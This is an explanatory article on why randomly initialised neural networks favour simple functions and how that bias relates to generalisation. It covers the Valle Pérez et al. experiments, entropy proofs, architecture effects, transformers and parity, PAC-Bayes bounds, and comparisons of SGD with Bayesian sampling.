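# The bias of neural networks' parameter-function map towards simple functions

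## How weights map to functions, and why simple functions should dominate

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network computes one particular function, for instance from images to labels. The network's parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019, argued that randomly chosen weights give simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones. They proposed this bias as the main reason large networks work on data they have never seen.

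### The generalisation puzzle

Training starts with random weights and a training set of inputs paired with their correct answers. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a few examples at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them. Training error is the share of the training set that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong. A network generalises if its test error is also low.

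Older theory gives good reason to expect a network with far more weights than data points to overfit. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, illustrates this by fitting curves to five data points. A polynomial with two parameters misses the trend, one with five captures it, and one with fifty overfits, hitting every point but predicting badly in between. A network with about 4,000 weights should do even worse, yet on every run it produced a smooth curve through the same five points. The network could also produce less smooth curves, because when Mingard added points well off the curve, it fit those too.

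The best-known demonstration on real data comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary networks without changing the SGD settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their test error rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing. With the true labels, the same networks reached low training and test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a problem for the classical account. If the networks could express only a modest range of functions, their training error on random labels would have been high. Regularisation, the family of techniques used to limit overfitting, doesn't solve the problem either, since Zhang and colleagues found that networks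 generalise without it.

So the training data alone cannot explain why the network generalises. With two classes and $m$ inputs whose labels the network has not seen, $2^m$ different functions fit the training set perfectly, one for each way of labelling the unseen inputs, and most of them do badly on the test set. Something must favour a few of these functions over the rest. Such a preference is called an inductive bias. It might come from SGD steering towards good solutions, but Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for it in the network before training.

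### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map is $\mathcal{M}:\Theta\to\mathcal{F}$, $\theta\mapsto f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a complete setting of the weights and $f_\theta$ is the resulting function. "Function" here means the network's final decisions on a fixed set of inputs. A threshold turns the network's real-valued output into a 0 or a 1, so a small change in the weights usually leaves every decision unchanged. Vast numbers of weight settings therefore produce the same function.

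If we draw the weights at random, for example each one independently from a normal distribution, the probability that the network computes $f$ is the prior over functions, $P(f)$. It measures how much of weight space produces $f$.

When a network's weights are drawn at random, some functions are far more likely than others. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, an explainer by a co-author of several of the Oxford papers, describes a network that sorts 100 images of handwritten digits into odd and even. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible labellings, so each would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$ if all were equally likely. In ten million random draws of the weights, the most common labelling had a probability of 0.05.

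That shows bias, but bias towards what? An answer needs a measure of simplicity.

### Kolmogorov complexity and a stand-in for it

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, because a short program can print either. A typical string of coin flips can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant. However, no general procedure can compute $K$, because it would have to determine which programs eventually halt.

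In practice researchers fall back on compression. A function of $n$ binary inputs has $2^n$ possible inputs, so listing its outputs in order gives a string of $2^n$ bits. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts a string into "words", starting a new one whenever it meets a pattern it has not seen before, and regular strings need few words. With $N_w$ for the number of words, the version in these papers is

$$K_{LZ}(x)=\begin{cases}\log_2 n, & x \text{ all 0s or all 1s}\\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n\,\big[N_w(x)+N_w(x\text{ reversed})\big], & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

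where $n$ now stands for the length of the string. A constant string of 128 bits scores $\log_2 128 = 7$. The alternating string 0101… needs three words in either direction and scores 21. The measure has a blind spot for strings like the digits of π, which it rates as complex because it finds no repeats in them.

### Why frequent outputs must be simple

The theory behind the claim predates its application to networks and is much more general. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, start from a theorem about a universal computer that runs random bits as its program. Each program of length $l$ occurs with probability $2^{-l}$. The shortest program that produces an output $x$ has length $K(x)$, so $x$ appears with probability at least $2^{-K(x)}$. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that all the longer programs together raise this probability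 by at most a constant factor.

A neural network is not a universal computer, and Levin's lower limit does not carry over to it. The upper limit does, in a weaker form, by a coding argument. Take any map, give it random inputs, and call the probability of output $x$ again $P(x)$. Anyone who has the map can run through all the inputs and tabulate how often each output occurs. A standard code then gives frequent outputs short code words, of length about $1-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. The code word, together with the map, is enough to reconstruct $x$. So the complexity of $x$, for someone who already has the map, cannot exceed that length by more than a constant, and a frequent output must have a short description. If the map itself takes few bits to describe, the proviso about already having it hardly matters. Replacing $K$ with a computable approximation $\tilde K$, and letting two constants absorb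 the slack, gives

$$P(x)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(x)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map and not on $x$. Dingle and colleagues call this last step an ansatz, so it is an educated guess and not a theorem. It held up well when they tried it on RNA folding, a model of circadian rhythms, a financial trading model and a model of plant growth. They expect it to apply under five conditions:

1. The map is simple: describing it takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output. The recipe "read in the weights, fill the layers, evaluate every input" grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs $n$, while a typical Boolean function takes $2^n$ bits to write down. (The appendix of the network paper misprints this as $2^{2^n}$, which is the number of such functions.)
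2. The map is redundant, with many more inputs than outputs. For a network this means many more weight settings than functions.
3. There are many possible outputs. In very small systems the pattern blurs.
4. The map is nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias at all.
5. The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which are simple in truth but look complex to a compression algorithm.

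Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that they understand the condition on pseudorandom outputs least. They support it empirically, having found no function with both high probability and high LZ complexity.

The map must be simple because a complex one can be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a matrix of random +1s and −1s and then thresholds the result. More than half of the inputs map to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these outputs are no simpler than the others, because the random entries of the matrix determine which outputs are favoured. When the researchers used matrices that follow a simple pattern instead, the map favoured simple outputs.

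The argument so far gives only an upper bound, which describes the form a bias would take but does not prove that there is one. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) notes that the bound "on its own does not force a map to be biased". A map that made all $N$ outputs equally likely, each with probability $1/N$, would also satisfy it. Dingle and colleagues estimate $a$ as $\log_2 N$ divided by the largest complexity, with $b$ near zero, so the bound is $1/N$ at the most complex output and higher everywhere else.

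Simple outputs can also be rare, because the bound limits their probability only from above. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so such outputs cannot account for much of the total probability. Even when one simple function is vastly more likely than one complex function, simple functions may not dominate as a group, because complex functions are so much more numerous.

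### Counting functions in a small network

Whether networks are in fact biased therefore has to be tested by experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough that they could count how often it produced each function. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}\approx 3.4\times10^{38}$ possible functions, and the researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. They then drew the weights at random, up to $10^{10}$ times, and counted how often each function came up. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference here, though the choice of activation function and the spread of the weights can matter a good deal in other networks.

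Ranked from most to least frequent, the functions followed Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}.$$

This formula has no adjustable parameters, because the logarithm only makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $\ln 2^{128}\approx 88.7$, the top-ranked function has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with $3\times10^{-39}$ if all functions were equally likely.

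The paper's most quoted figure, that $P(f)$ spans 39 orders of magnitude, comes from extending the fitted curve to the last of the $2^{128}$ ranks. Ten billion draws can show a range of about ten orders of magnitude at most, and the rest is extrapolation. The extrapolation has some support, because the probabilities must sum to one, so the height of the curve at the top depends on how far the pattern continues. If the pattern had stopped near rank $10^8$, roughly where functions become too rare for the sample, the top function would have needed a probability of about 5%. Mingard later tested Zipf's law on several architectures. With 20 images there are only about a million labelings, and $10^8$ draws reach practically all of them. The law held over most of the range, apart from the first few ranks and a faster drop at the very end. With 100 images the draws miss most labelings, but the height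 of the curve matched the value expected if Zipf's law holds across all ranks.

By the same arithmetic, all the functions with a probability above $10^{-10}$ together hold only about a fifth of the total probability on the fitted curve. Most random networks therefore compute functions so rare that each is expected to appear at most once in ten billion draws.

A ranking by frequency doesn't show which functions are simple, so the researchers also plotted each function's probability against its LZ complexity, using $10^8$ draws. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and the highest probability at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, as the bound predicts. They left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance suggests a probability of $10^{-8}$ when the true value may be far smaller. The trend also held when they measured complexity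 by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function or by the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input.

The significance of the match with Kolmogorov complexity is open to dispute. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some description length and so favours simplicity by some standard, which means that calling this prior a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior is not very useful, or even meaningful. That seems right as an objection to the broader interpretation, but it doesn't affect the measurement, because the LZ measure came from earlier work on quite different systems and could have failed to predict anything about networks.

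In a more realistic test, Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 random CIFAR10 images and a four-layer convolutional network (the usual design for images). They drew the network's weights at random 250 times and recorded how each draw labelled the images. With $2^{1000}$ possible labelings, they couldn't estimate probabilities by counting, so they calculated them with the Gaussian process approximation, a formula for the outputs of random networks that is exact when the layers are infinitely wide. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a differently labelled point close by. Probability and complexity were again closely correlated, with simpler labelings more probable. This is weaker evidence than the Boolean count, because the probabilities are computed rather than observed and the complexity measure captures only sensitivity to small changes,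 which is one aspect of simplicity. The approximation agreed very well with direct counts on a fully connected network, but the researchers made that comparison only for sets of ten images.

### What is proved about random networks

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, set out to prove that a bias exists, which the bound assumes. Their main result concerns the perceptron, the simplest neural network. It multiplies each of $n$ binary inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Let $t$ be the number of the $2^n$ possible input strings for which it outputs 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of weights unchanged, every $t$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ has the same probability, $2^{-n}$.

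The case $n=2$ shows how the proof works. Suppose the sizes of the two weights are fixed first, with $a>b>0$, and their signs are chosen afterwards. If the weights are $a$ and $b$, the inputs 10, 01 and 11 all give positive sums, so $t=3$. If they are $a$ and $-b$, only 10 and 11 do, so $t=2$. If they are $-a$ and $b$, only 01 does, so $t=1$. If they are $-a$ and $-b$, no input does, so $t=0$. Each choice of signs gives a different $t$, and all the choices are equally likely. The same holds for any $n$.

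Making every value of $t$ equally likely strongly favours some functions over others, because the number of functions sharing each value's probability varies. Only one function has $t=0$ and only $n$ perceptron functions have $t=1$, while the middle values have a great many. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128, whereas tossing a coin for each of the 128 outputs would produce it with probability $2^{-128}$.

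What the theorem establishes is a bias towards low entropy. The entropy of a Boolean function depends only on the fraction $p$ of inputs that it sends to 1:

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is near zero when the outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they split evenly. Low entropy implies low complexity, because a short list of exceptions is enough to describe the function. But simple functions can also have high entropy. The string 0101…, for example, has maximum entropy and is about as simple as a string can be. A network could therefore favour lopsided outputs without favouring simplicity in any wider sense.

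Evidence suggests that the bias extends beyond entropy, though this has not been proved. Among the seven-input perceptron functions with exactly 64 ones, which all have maximum entropy, Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most probable were those that copy one input bit, such as 0101…. Unlike the entropy result, this preference depends on the shape of the weight distribution.

For deeper networks, the researchers proved that each added ReLU layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged, in the limit of infinitely wide layers and with no threshold terms. With enough layers this becomes a defect, because very deep random networks of this kind almost always compute a constant function. The researchers also report an exception to the bias. If the inputs use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold term always splits them evenly, because opposite inputs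 get opposite answers. Adding layers quickly restores the usual bias.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, measured simplicity by how many input bits must be flipped to change the label. They proved that for wide random ReLU networks on strings of $n$ bits, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ flips away. If bits are flipped at random, the average number of flips needed grows in proportion to $n$. For a function picked uniformly from all possible ones, the nearest such string is on average one flip away, and random flipping takes two. At $n=784$, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit, the lower bound for the networks is a little over four flips, and simulations suggest that random flipping takes around 260.

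A rough argument explains the proportionality. If the network's raw output has variance $Q$, flipping one bit changes it by a random amount with variance at most about $4Q/n$. If we treat successive changes as independent, it takes about $n/4$ flips before their sum is as large as the output and can reverse its sign.

Functions that resist flips in this way all have low Kolmogorov complexity, but many simple functions do not resist them. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a one-line program, yet any single flip reverses its output. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes parity with a probability exponentially small in $n$. Mingard derived a similar result for a network whose weights take only a few discrete values: the parity functions are far less likely than other functions of comparable complexity, and the gap widens as inputs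 are added. Both results are consistent with the upper bound, which allows a simple function to be rare. Low Kolmogorov complexity therefore doesn't guarantee high probability, and random networks are biased towards a narrower class of functions, those whose output seldom changes when a few input bits do.

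## How strong the bias is, and which networks have it

Simple functions can be likelier one by one and still lose out as a group, because there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. To see whether they do, we have to add up the probabilities at each level of complexity. The sum is the complexity prior,

$$P(K)=\sum_{f:\ \tilde K(f)=K}P(f),$$

the total probability that a random network computes some function of complexity $K$.

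If $P(f)$ is proportional to $2^{-K}$, each extra bit of complexity $K$ halves the probability of a function and doubles the number of functions, so every complexity level has the same total probability. If the bias is weaker, with $P(f)$ proportional to $2^{-K/2}$, a function with $K = 20$ is still $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times likelier than one with $K = 100$. But there are $2^{80}$ times as many functions with $K = 100$, so their total probability is $2^{40}$ times larger.

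The strength of the bias greatly affects how many examples a learner needs. Suppose the target is a function of seven bits with complexity 20, on a scale from 0 to 128. A function unrelated to the target fits $m$ training labels by chance with probability $2^{-m}$. Under the $2^{-K}$ prior, the functions that fit by chance at each complexity level have a combined weight of about $2^{-m}$, against $2^{-20}$ for the target, so the target outweighs all of them together after about 27 examples. Under the $2^{-K/2}$ prior, the chance fits at the highest level alone have a combined weight of $2^{64-m}$, against $2^{-10}$ for the target, and the target outweighs the chance fits at all levels only after about 76 of the 128 possible examples. With no bias, the learner has to see practically every input.

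### Weakening the bias on purpose

The prior of a ReLU network stays nearly the same however its weights are drawn. This made it hard to show that the bias, and not some other property of the networks, was responsible for good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used networks with the activation function tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The strength of the bias in a tanh network depends on the initialisation width $\sigma_w$, which is the standard deviation of the random weights, up to a scaling by layer size. At large $\sigma_w$ the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. The paper's *Supplementary Information* shows that the bias vanishes in the limit of infinite layer width, depth and $\sigma_w$,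 where each output is an independent coin flip and all functions are equally likely.

The main experiment used seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, with $10^8$ random draws and $\sigma_w$ between 1 and 8. At $\sigma_w=1$, $P(f)$ looked much as it does for ReLU networks and $P(K)$ was nearly flat, as in the first toy case. At $\sigma_w=8$, $P(K)$ was heavily concentrated on complex functions, but the researchers estimate that each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function. This factor is an extrapolation, because the average probability is $3\times10^{-39}$, which puts the simplest functions at around $3\times10^{-14}$, far too small to show up in $10^8$ draws.

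Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts each, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set perfectly. On simple targets the $\sigma_w=8$ network did much worse than the $\sigma_w=1$ network. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the $\sigma_w=1$ network most often learned one simpler than the target. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions fitting the training data did no better than guessing.

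A bias towards simplicity can't help on every target, because all learners perform equally well when averaged over every possible target (the "no free lunch" theorems). Gains on simple functions must therefore be offset by losses on others. On parity, for instance, a network can do worse than chance. The loss on any one function can be small, because there are so many complex functions.

In another test the researchers capped the complexity of the functions a learner could return, this time with 100 training examples. If the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training set. They did best with the cap exactly at the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the error of the unbiased learner grew in a straight line, as a classical bound predicts:

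$$\epsilon\le\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|-\ln\delta}{m}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the test error, $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of functions allowed, $m$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$. Since $|\mathcal H|$ grows like $2^K$, its logarithm grows in proportion to the cap $K$. The $\sigma_w=1$ network hardly changed when the cap was lifted. In 10,000 runs it never returned a function with a complexity above about 70, although it could have. The $\sigma_w=8$ network never returned one with a complexity below about 70.

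The prior $P(K)$ could also be used to predict the complexity of the functions that SGD found. For each complexity level, the researchers took the five functions closest to the target and calculated how likely they were to fit $m$ examples. Multiplying this likelihood by $P(K)$ reproduced the main features of SGD's distribution of complexities at both settings of $\sigma_w$. The calculation assumes that SGD behaves much like random sampling.

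Tests on images gave similar results. The researchers trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs until the networks fit every training label. Test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth. On the digits, raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 moved $P(K)$ towards complex functions, as measured by the critical sample ratio. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the more biased network. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here is that the results resemble the Boolean ones.

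The experiments are good evidence that the strength of the bias matters, and that a preference for individual simple functions isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about which kind of simplicity matters, because raising $\sigma_w$ makes the outputs both less compressible and more sensitive to small changes in the input, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### What the reviewers disputed

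In the published *Peer Review File*, one anonymous reviewer calls the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic" and proposes limiting the title's claim to networks of that size. The researchers compare their network to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the behaviour they want to explain. They argue that their network keeps the puzzle of overfitting, since it can express all $2^{128}$ functions and can easily be made to overfit. Their calculations for infinitely wide networks also gave similar results. The reviewer was not persuaded, and the researchers then added a test with 128 inputs. In that test, an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger $\sigma_w$ didn't generalise at all.

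Another reviewer raised a more substantial objection, asking what was left to explain when theorists can already calculate the error of very wide networks. These networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which predict the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Their error is low when a few of the kernel's dominant patterns, called its leading eigenfunctions, can describe the target. The researchers replied that such calculations give the size of the error but don't explain why the target and the kernel match. They argued that explaining the match requires considering all the functions the network could have learned but didn't. The reviewer recommended publishing the revised paper.

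The $2^{-K}$ prior explains why complex functions don't swamp simple ones, but not why the targets people care about should be simple. The paper only suggests that these targets are simple because of the structure of the natural world.

### Architecture sets the preference

The tanh results imply that not all neural networks have the bias. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, had already made this point about the original Boolean experiment, which used only ReLU networks. They wrote each function of $d$ bits as a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the bits, and counted a function as simple if parities on few bits make up most of it. In an infinitely wide random network, each parity's coefficient is a random number whose typical size depends only on how many bits the parity involves. In ReLU networks a single component of the sum dominates,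 so a typical random network is close to a very simple function. With sigmoid-like activations such as tanh, larger network weights and more layers can make the bias arbitrarily weak, and in the extreme case the random function is white noise.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined the components of modern networks one at a time. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its frequencies, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by LZ compression. The three measures agreed closely. They concluded that each architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low.

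ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or layers were added. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, produced some of the lowest complexity seen. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect on it.

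How strong the bias looks depends on the inputs and on the measure of complexity. The researchers report that virtually all their random ReLU networks were simple, which seems to conflict with the nearly flat $P(K)$ in the Boolean experiment, but the set-ups differ. A smooth function on a fine two-dimensional grid changes little between neighbouring points, whereas the Boolean experiment thresholds the output and evaluates it at the 128 corners of a seven-dimensional cube.

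Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose weights were the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data. In ordinary architectures, the complexity of the network's function before training correlated strongly with its complexity afterwards, and a preference for higher complexity helped on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic. *Neural Redshift* suggests that ReLUs and residual connections may be popular partly because they create the bias towards simple functions. If so, the bias is common in practice partly because engineers kept the designs that worked.

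A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), describes a method for learning new activation functions from scratch. It argues that the usual bias is a handicap in some applications, including solving differential equations and representing sharp edges in images. According to Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the specialised activations can produce a bias towards complexity instead.

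### Transformers and parity

Language models use the transformer architecture, whose attention layers combine information from all positions in a sequence. Teney and colleagues report that Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already prefer low-complexity sequences. In Teney and colleagues' own experiments, transformers with random weights also produced simple sequences, and changing the architecture altered how simple the sequences were.

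For trained transformers, most of the evidence concerns sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips in the input that change the output. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) found that transformers learn less sensitive Boolean functions than LSTMs do, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result and builds on it.

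Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that the preference exists before training. They considered transformers with random weights that read strings of $N$ bits. Attention averages over the whole string, so one bit normally has an influence of order $1/N$ on the output, unless layer normalisation magnifies it. The proof shows that large magnification is rare. With probability 1, once the strings are long enough, at least

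$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

of them have sensitivity zero, where $D$ is the network's width and $L$ its number of layers. Parity has no such strings, because every flip changes its output. A random transformer therefore almost surely fails to compute parity at sufficient length.

This result shows a bias, not just that insensitive functions are more common. For a function chosen by coin flips, each of the $2^N$ strings has sensitivity zero with probability $2^{-N}$, so the expected number of such strings is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A random transformer is certain to have many such strings.

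However, the theorem implies little about any particular length. It also rules out the function that copies the first bit, yet transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, the skew towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and transformers trained on parity failed to reach the right sensitivities. But they learned majority, which outputs 1 when most bits are 1 and has many strings of sensitivity zero.

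Low sensitivity can help with noisy data. Peters and colleagues flipped some input bits at random during training, without changing the labels, and tested on clean inputs. When the target was the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. When the target was instead a random function of a few bits, transformers usually failed on clean inputs, even though they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible.

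Noise in the inputs can make a wrong function the best predictor. Suppose the target outputs 1 only for the input 111, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. An observed 111 was really 111 only $0.7^3\approx34\%$ of the time, so the best prediction from noisy data is always 0. Any learner would go wrong here, whatever its bias. The bias matters when the true function and a less sensitive one predict the noisy data about equally well. Peters and colleagues constructed such cases, and the transformers learned the less sensitive function.

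Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on parities of half the bits in a string. With 8,000 examples, both reliably learned the parity for 16-bit strings, although they were trained on at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Parity is very improbable in a random network, but it only has to be more probable than the other functions that fit the data, and the ones that memorise the data are also very improbable. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network learned the parity for 22-bit strings. The transformer did better with noisy labels and worse with long parities. In a fixed number of training steps, it even did worse when the data was more varied, because it learned more slowly. The comparison is loose, since the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, and learning speed is not the same as the prior $P(f)$.

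### Two other meanings of simplicity bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learn the low-frequency components of a function, its broad and gradual variations, faster than its rapid fluctuations. This spectral bias arises during training, whereas $P(f)$ is fixed before training starts. Both depend on the activation function. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that spectral bias disappears when the usual ReLU is replaced with a modified version called the Hat function.

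Shah and colleagues (2020) used "simplicity bias" in another sense, to mean the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. According to Paren's summary, networks can rely on the simplest feature alone, even when a more complex one predicts better, which makes them fragile when the data change. A prior that favours simple functions could contribute to this reliance, but the study examined trained networks and used a different measure of simplicity, so we can't infer from it how strongly $P(f)$ favours simple functions.

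The preference for simple features also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor that uses bits once to describe its rule and then more bits for each example the rule predicts poorly. If a complex rule takes $\Delta L$ more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves $\Delta D$ bits per example, it gives the shorter total description when the number of examples exceeds $\Delta L/\Delta D$. For a rule that takes 900 extra bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per image, this happens after 4,500 images.

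The test used coloured handwritten digits, in which colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label and shape was a more reliable one. The networks switched between features in the order the model predicted. More data helped them switch from colour to shape. But when the images also carried watermarks that were highly predictive and hard to memorise, enough data led the networks to use those too, which made them less reliable in new settings.

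## Whether trained networks inherit the bias

The prior $P(f)$ describes networks with random weights, but the networks people use are trained. SGD might find functions that random sampling almost never produces, in which case the prior would explain little about trained networks. The calculation for the tanh networks assumed that this does not happen.

### A guarantee for randomly sampled networks

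Valle Pérez and colleagues linked the bias to test error with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits a learner's error using a prior fixed before the data arrive. The key quantity is the marginal likelihood $P(S)$, the probability that a random network labels all $m$ examples in the training set $S$ correctly. Suppose we draw networks at random and keep only those that fit $S$. If $\epsilon$ is their average test error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

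$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

A function with test error $\epsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Functions with at least that much error are therefore expected to contribute no more than $(1-\epsilon)^m$ to $P(S)$. If $P(S)$ is much larger, most of it must come from functions with lower error.

The researchers applied the bound to 10,000 images at a time, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound was 0.134, which makes the left side of the inequality 0.144. If we take $\delta=0.05$ for illustration, $\ln(1/P(S))$ is about 1,426 and $P(S)$ is about $10^{-619}$. If all labelings were equally likely, each would have a much lower probability of $2^{-10000}$, or about $10^{-3010}$.

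The network's actual error on MNIST was 0.023. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the bound was 0.175 and the actual error 0.071. On CIFAR10, the bound was 0.485 and the actual error 0.320. Random guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.5, so the CIFAR10 bound is only slightly better than chance. But the bounds ranked the datasets in the same order as the actual errors did, and they rose along with the actual error when the researchers corrupted more of the labels.

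The bound depends on the variance of the weights assumed in the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance after SGD training was about a tenth of the value they had assumed. When they used the measured variance instead, the bounds rose above 50% at every level of label corruption. They point out that the prior that best describes SGD need not have this variance. They also concede that SGD may favour better solutions than the parameter-function map alone would predict.

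*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Early predictions, made with hardly any data, count as much as late ones, but only the late ones show how well the trained model will do. In the MNIST example, the geometric mean of the 10,000 factors is about 0.87. The bound is roughly one minus this mean, so it counts the early predictions too, which helps to explain why it is so far above the final error.

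A model with a low marginal likelihood can therefore still generalise well. For example, Lotfi and colleagues generated noisy data from a sum of waves with nine frequencies. After about 50 data points, a model with all nine frequencies predicted new points better than a model with three, but the smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. They also compared 25 image networks and found that, under some priors, those with a higher marginal likelihood had lower test accuracy. That comparison used the Laplace approximation, which heavily penalises networks with many weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to the Gaussian process estimates.

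The theorem still holds despite this critique. If the prior is fixed in advance, a high enough $P(S)$ guarantees low error for random networks that fit the data. Comparing $k$ priors weakens the guarantee only a little, because it adds $\ln k$ to the numerator. For a hundred priors, that adds 4.6 to 1,426. But the critique does show that a low $P(S)$ can't be taken as a sign of poor generalisation, and that architectures can't be ranked by $P(S)$ alone.

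### Comparing SGD with random sampling

The bound applies to trained networks only under an assumption that Valle Pérez and colleagues state informally: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." The zero-error region is the set of weight settings that fit the training data. They made a first check of this assumption on the seven-input Boolean network, using training sets of 118 of the 128 inputs. Two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as a Gaussian process predicted when its initialisation width was 10, but the match was significantly worse at a width of 1. They could not test plain SGD because it did not reach zero training error on this task.

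Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran a much larger comparison. The Bayesian posterior is

$$P_B(f|S)=\begin{cases}P(f)/P(S), & f\text{ fits }S\\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Conditioning on the data removes the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so the posterior keeps the prior's bias. The optimiser probability $P_{SGD}(f|S)$ is the chance that training on $S$ from a random start ends at $f$. If this probability matches the posterior, the preference for some fitting functions over others existed before training.

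Their main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. It learned to tell odd digits from even ones on 10,000 MNIST images, and training stopped as soon as it made no errors on them. The researchers identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so there were again about $10^{30}$ possible functions. They trained between $10^4$ and $10^6$ networks per setting and counted how often each function came up. They used the Gaussian process approximation for $P_B$.

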